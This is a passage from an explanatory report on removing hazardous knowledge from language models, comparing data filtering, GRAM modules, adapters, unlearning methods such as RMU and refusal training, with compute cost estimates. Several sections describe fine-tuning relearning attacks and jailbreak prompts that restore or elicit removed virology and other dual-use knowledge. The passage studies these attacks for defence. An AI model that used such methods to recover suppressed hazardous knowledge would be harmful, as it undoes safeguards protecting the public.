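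Roland and colleagues compare models by a compute ratio, which is the share of its training run that an ordinary model needed to predict a subject as well as the tested model does. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means that the tested model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. They first tried this on children's stories, with models of 26 million parameters and four story topics to forget.

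| Method | General text | Topics kept | Topics forgotten | Forgotten topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtered model with adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning with MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM was almost indistinguishable from filtering, while fine-tuning nearly reversed unlearning. Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on the forgotten topics, presumably because a model can learn most of what it needs to predict one children's story from other children's stories.

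The main experiment used models of 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again came close to filtering in the abilities it preserved, the abilities it removed and its resistance to fine-tuning. When the researchers gradually turned up a module, the model regained its ability in that subject, and its performance on general text did not change. Deleting a module mainly hurt predictions of a small set of specialist tokens, which suggests that the module held knowledge of the subject rather than a general skill.

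Adapters, a simpler design, did nearly as well here. The developer trains a core model on filtered text, freezes it, and adds a small set of extra weights for each sensitive subject. Several GRAM modules could work together without loss, whereas combining adapters generally made the model worse. GRAM also worked better with missing labels. When the researchers hid the labels on half of the training data, the filtered and adapter models scored 0.85 on the forgotten subjects, but GRAM scored 0.60. Once labelled texts have made a module specialise in virology, for example, it seems to absorb most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology texts too.

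This could be GRAM's most useful property, since no filter catches everything. But the researchers hid labels at random, whereas real filters tend to miss particular kinds of document, such as informal discussions or texts that avoid technical terms. A module that isn't trained on any labelled examples of these may not absorb them. Roland and colleagues list non-random labelling errors as an open question in their post on Anthropic's alignment blog.

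The researchers also trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM stayed close to a filtered model at every size, and both fell further behind the ordinary model on the forgotten subjects as size increased. The larger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones. The results at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, the two largest sizes, are less certain because the researchers trained only one model of each kind at those sizes. GRAM's 5-billion-parameter result on virology, the subject it kept, also did not fit the pattern at the other sizes.

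The retraining test used only 512 passages per subject, about half a million tokens, compared with 305 million in the long test of filtered models. It also stayed the same size while the models and their training data grew. Half a million tokens is a little over 1% of the virology text used to train the 800-million-parameter model, and would be roughly 0.2% for the 5-billion-parameter model. Larger models might therefore have seemed more resistant because the attack was relatively weaker. Roland and colleagues describe the test as modelling a limited adversary, and expect that more data or compute would partly restore the knowledge, as it can in filtered models.

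The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether they could answer questions or help with a task, and did not train the models as chat assistants. MaxEnt was the only unlearning method in the comparison, so the results don't show that GRAM resists relearning longer than TAR or minor component unlearning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mentioned the research in July 2026 as a possible way to make open-weight models safer, according to AE Studio (2026). Anthropic had not applied GRAM to its production models when the research came out.

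### Unlearning or a cheaper form of retraining?

Distillation into a fresh network is retraining. The developer discards the old weights and trains new ones on a large amount of text, using the unlearned model only for predictions to copy. In the experiment with two students, both learned the same behaviour but only the one with new weights resisted relearning, which shows that the protection comes from the retraining.

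UNDO combines unlearning with retraining, and α sets the proportions. On the Korean task, resistance to relearning rose roughly in line with the compute spent on repairing the damage from the reset. Even a light reset helped, so the method is of some use to a developer who lacks the compute for a full one. But UNDO matched data filtering only when it used nearly as much compute as training the model again.

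GRAM is harder to classify. Deleting a module takes no training, but the developer has to plan for it before pretraining, as with splitting the training data into shards. An ordinary finished model has no module to delete. GRAM is best understood as a way to get several filtered models from one training run. It needed a fifth of the compute of training five filtered models, but a developer who wants only one model, without virology, would save no compute by using it.

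A defender of unlearning could object that the label doesn't matter if the knowledge is gone. This is a fair point about distillation, because many developers already distil large models into smaller ones to reduce running costs. Adding an unlearning step first would take little extra work, and the unlearned model would do much of the sorting that a filter otherwise has to do. Finding out whether this works better than distilling the original model on filtered text would require a separate comparison.

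The objection doesn't help a developer who has only a finished model and can't afford to train another. The relevant results for that developer are those for TAR, SAM and minor component unlearning. Of these, the combination of MLP breaking, gradient filtering and minor components has the most encouraging scores. The most useful next experiment would be to test whether it resists relearning on the same 305 million tokens used on the filtered models.

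## What each method costs and why researchers chose unlearning

One run of RMU on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about a minute on a fast GPU, while pretraining a model of that size takes more than 15,000 GPU-hours. This difference probably helps explain why unlearning researchers rarely compared their methods with filtering. It can't be the whole explanation, because they often left out refusal training too, which costs only a few dollars.

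### From one minute to 15,000 hours

*LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) gives settings for a run of RMU on Zephyr-7B, with 800 passages of 512 tokens each. RMU also trains on retain-set text, so suppose it used the same amount of that. The usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens then gives

tokens: 2 × 800 × 512 ≈ 8.2 × 10⁵

operations: 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (8.2 × 10⁵) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁶

This total leaves out any later testing and the computation for the frozen copy of the model, which must also process the retain-set text. But it counts every layer, while RMU uses only the first seven layers of Zephyr-7B and updates three of them, so the total is probably too high. Pretraining one of O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, 660,000 times this total.

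O'Brien and colleagues measured 558 trillion operations per second on each of their Nvidia H100 GPUs. At that speed, RMU would take 62 seconds. A short run would be less efficient, but even at a tenth of that speed, RMU would finish in about ten minutes. Each full pretraining run took 15,632 GPU-hours, or about five days on 128 GPUs.

GPU prices vary, so the table below uses a low assumption of $2 per GPU-hour and a high one of $7. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) supports the low figure. It puts the cost of reserving eight A100s, an older Nvidia GPU, from Amazon for five years at about $650,000, or $1.85 per GPU-hour. The high figure comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who did all their pretraining under a $476,000 contract and whose released models account for roughly 68,000 GPU-hours. Their actual price per GPU-hour was lower if the contract also covered runs they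 didn't release.

| Job | Operations | H100 time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, one run | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1 minute | 3–12 cents |
| Refusal training with DPO | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 50 minutes | $2–6 |
| Building and running the data filter | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 130 hours | $260–910 |
| Pretraining one model | 2.3 × 10²² | 15,632 hours | $31,000–109,000 |

The refusal training row assumes a 7-billion-parameter model and 40,000 pairs of answers, the number used in *Exclusive Unlearning*, with 500 tokens per answer. The times in the first three rows are the number of operations divided by the measured speed. The pretraining time is O'Brien and colleagues' figure and includes calculations that their software repeated to save memory.

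The estimate of 130 GPU-hours for the filter may be too low. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering took about a day and a half on a cluster of 80 H100s. If they reserved all 80 GPUs throughout, filtering took up 2,880 GPU-hours, or 18% of the GPU-hours for a pretraining run, although it needed only about 1% as many operations. Part of the reason may be that the keyword search runs on ordinary processors, which would leave the GPUs idle. A developer who reserved GPUs only for the classifier would presumably pay much less.

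Unlearning also costs more than a single run, because researchers have to search for settings that work. Li and colleagues tried RMU at layers from the third to the last and with 150, 300 or 500 batches. Testing every combination on Zephyr-7B would take 90 runs, or about two and a half GPU-hours if each batch had four passages from each set, and would still cost under $20.

These prices exclude the experts' time. The biology experiments on unlearning and filtering both relied on the WMDP texts, and creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than any single job in the table.

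Filtering adds only the cost of the filter when a developer is about to pretrain a model anyway. But a researcher who wants a filtered model for an experiment has to pay for the whole pretraining run, and for a second run if there is no matching unfiltered model to compare it with.

### What academic researchers can afford

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024, most of them PhD students. The typical researcher could use four GPUs for days. Some better-equipped researchers could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Most used their GPUs for fine-tuning, running trained models and training small ones, while 17% pretrained models with fewer than a billion parameters.

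The percentages are rough because Khandelwal and colleagues used a small sample, which they recruited through social media, Slack channels and word of mouth. A workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), is broadly consistent with them. It estimates that work on an existing model typically requires four to eight H100s and that few researchers will need hundreds of GPUs for weeks.

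Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to repeat the pretraining of several public models, by timing a few training steps and scaling up. The table shows their estimates for Pythia, a family of models from EleutherAI.

| Parameters | Days on four A100s | Days on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 | 1 |
| 410 million | 12 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 18 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 71 | 15 |
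| 6.9 billion | 170 | 32 |

The models in "Deep Ignorance" have the same design as the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model but were trained on more text. Training one of them on eight H100 GPUs would take 81 days, even if the GPUs ran as efficiently as O'Brien and colleagues' cluster.

Almost any of the researchers surveyed could therefore run RMU on a 7-billion-parameter model. Many could pretrain a pair of 160-million-parameter models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, in a week. A pair of 1-billion-parameter models would take four A100s five weeks, which only the better-equipped researchers could manage, and a pair of 6.9-billion-parameter models would take most of a year. When O'Brien announced his study, he called it one of only a handful of papers from outside the frontier companies to train large language models from scratch.

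Very small models have learned too little to show an effect on WMDP, the benchmark that most unlearning papers use. Rathi and Radford filtered out medical knowledge for this reason, and Lee and colleagues used Korean and arithmetic. Academics could have compared unlearning with filtering on a harmless subject years ago, but not easily on WMDP.

### Did compute limits steer researchers to unlearning?

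Khandelwal and colleagues make this argument about AI research as a whole, so applying it to unlearning is an inference. They write that because pretraining is so expensive, research groups "often opt out of conducting controlled experiments involving pre-training". They also think researchers overestimate the difficulty. They found that with better settings, four A100s could train the billion-parameter Pythia in 18 days instead of 41.

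Most of the experiments that filtered hazardous or specialist knowledge out of language models with over a billion parameters involved Anthropic, OpenAI, or EleutherAI working with the UK government. Even O'Brien and colleagues needed donated GPUs to develop their filter and a national computing cluster for the fine-tuning attacks, and they stopped pretraining early partly for financial reasons. This supports the view that the cost of filtering led other researchers to choose unlearning.

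Unlearning papers tend to give a different reason for not filtering, which is that the documents to remove are hard to find. Deeb and Roger called filtering impractical because of the size of the datasets. *Exclusive Unlearning*, from April 2026, later called it "unrealistic" to remove all harmful content from such large collections in advance, and described unlearning as a "low-cost alternative". It gives no figure or study to support the claim that filtering is unrealistic, and by then O'Brien and colleagues had filtered more than 400 million documents.

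The claim is true if it means that no filter can catch everything harmful. But unlearning has much the same problem. *Exclusive Unlearning* goes on to argue that developers can't list every harmful expression a model should forget, and proposes its own method for that reason. Filtering out one subject, such as virology, is a more modest goal than filtering out all harmful content, and it is the relevant goal for a comparison on WMDP.

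The compute required also doesn't explain the missing comparisons with refusal training, which takes less than an hour on one GPU by the estimates above and requires no pretraining. *Exclusive Unlearning* did include such a comparison, with 40,000 examples each for DPO and ordinary unlearning. The table shows the share of jailbreak prompts that succeeded, for each of two prompt sets, in its experiments on preserving medical abilities.

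| Model | DPO (%) | Ordinary unlearning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.7 and 5.3 | 21.0 and 22.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.5 and 2.5 | 25.5 and 23.3 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 20.8 and 20.1 | 22.5 and 22.9 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 28.6 and 25.8 | 42.1 and 41.9 |

Refusal training did better in all eight comparisons, though only slightly on the smaller OLMo model. Unlearning did as well or better on harmful questions asked directly, but the table shows that including a baseline that takes little compute can change the assessment of an unlearning method.

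A better explanation may be that researchers left out refusal training because they thought they already knew how it would do. Li and colleagues had presented unlearning as removing the knowledge that refusal training only suppresses. Anyone who accepts that has little reason to compare the two methods, because they have different goals. Łucki and colleagues' attacks later showed how much researchers had left untested by assuming this.

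Money may also be only part of the reason the WMDP paper has no filtering baseline. Its datasets and questions cost over $200,000, which would have paid for between one and six pretraining runs at the prices above. But Li and colleagues would also have needed a working filter, a large cluster and people who knew how to use it, and they were writing for companies that wanted to fix finished models. This is a guess about what they could have done, since they don't discuss the option.

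Habit is probably another reason. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* used Zephyr-7B "as specified in the WMDP benchmark", and a new method is easiest to compare with old ones on the same model. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still starts from Zephyr-7B and another finished model, Phi-1.5B. For both models, it reports that its method scored lower than RMU on the hazardous questions and slightly higher on MMLU. Those results are easy to compare with earlier work, but neither model has a counterpart among the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released.

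Compute limits are therefore a good explanation for the lack of filtered models at the scale WMDP requires, but they don't explain the lack of other baselines well. Someone would have to ask the researchers how much these limits mattered.

### When unlearning is the only practical option

Researchers would have had good reason to study unlearning even if pretraining were cheap, because requests to delete personal data usually arrive after training, when it is too late to filter. Pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model again for each request would cost at least $31,000 at the prices above, and a leading company's model would cost far more. Unlearning might cost a few cents per request, although a regulator may want better evidence of removal than today's methods can give.

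Developers may also recognise a hazard late. Suppose a company finishes a model and then learns that an obscure branch of chemistry is more dangerous than anyone had realised. It can filter texts on the subject out of the next model's training data, but for the current model it has to choose between unlearning, refusal training and controls outside the model. Speed matters here as well as price, since even repeating O'Brien and colleagues' modest training run would take five days on 128 GPUs, after the company had built and tested the filter.

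Many organisations never pretrain a model. A hospital or a small software company may download an open-weight model and adapt it, often without access to the original training data. Li and colleagues use this to argue for unlearning. Their argument overlaps with the one from compute, because most academics are in the same position, but better unlearning would also be useful to these organisations.

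A company may also want one model for the public and another for approved customers who need the dual-use knowledge. It can pretrain once and apply unlearning to a copy, whereas ordinary filtering would require it to pretrain twice. This favours unlearning over ordinary filtering, but refusal training can also produce a public version with little compute, and removable modules like those in GRAM can provide both versions from one pretraining run.

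All four are reasons to develop unlearning, but they don't justify testing it without a filtered model for comparison. Even a company that can only use unlearning would want to know how much knowledge the method leaves behind.

### Using someone else's filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues released 18 models, including the unfiltered one and several filtered to different degrees, and suggest using them as a test-bed for unlearning. By downloading one filtered and one unfiltered model, a researcher can compare unlearning with filtering in biology and avoid about 31,000 GPU-hours of pretraining, worth between $63,000 and $219,000.

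The researcher would apply unlearning to the unfiltered model, then fine-tune the unlearned and filtered models in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues say that their long fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, a newer GPU than the H100. If each run took that long, four runs on each of three models (unfiltered, unlearned and filtered) would take 408 GPU-hours. At the same prices, that would cost $800 to $2,900 and take a little over four days on four H200s. Most academics have slower GPUs and would need longer, but they could also do fewer runs.

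O'Brien and colleagues ran this comparison for circuit breaking, and other researchers could use the released models to run it for RMU, NPO or any of the newer methods that aim to resist relearning.

The choice of filtered model would affect the result. One of the released models used a much more lenient filter than those in the main experiments. This filter removed only documents that its classifier scored above 0.5, instead of about 0.01, so it dropped 0.94% of the pretraining documents, compared with 8.42% for the strong filter. The lenient filter probably kept more harmless biology but also let more hazardous text through. If an unlearned model recovers much faster than both the strictly and the leniently filtered models, a flaw in either filter is unlikely to explain the difference.

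The models are less useful for other comparisons. They aren't chat assistants, so researchers would have to teach them to follow instructions before testing refusal training. They also cover only biology, so a researcher comparing unlearning with filtering on cybersecurity would need a different pair of models.
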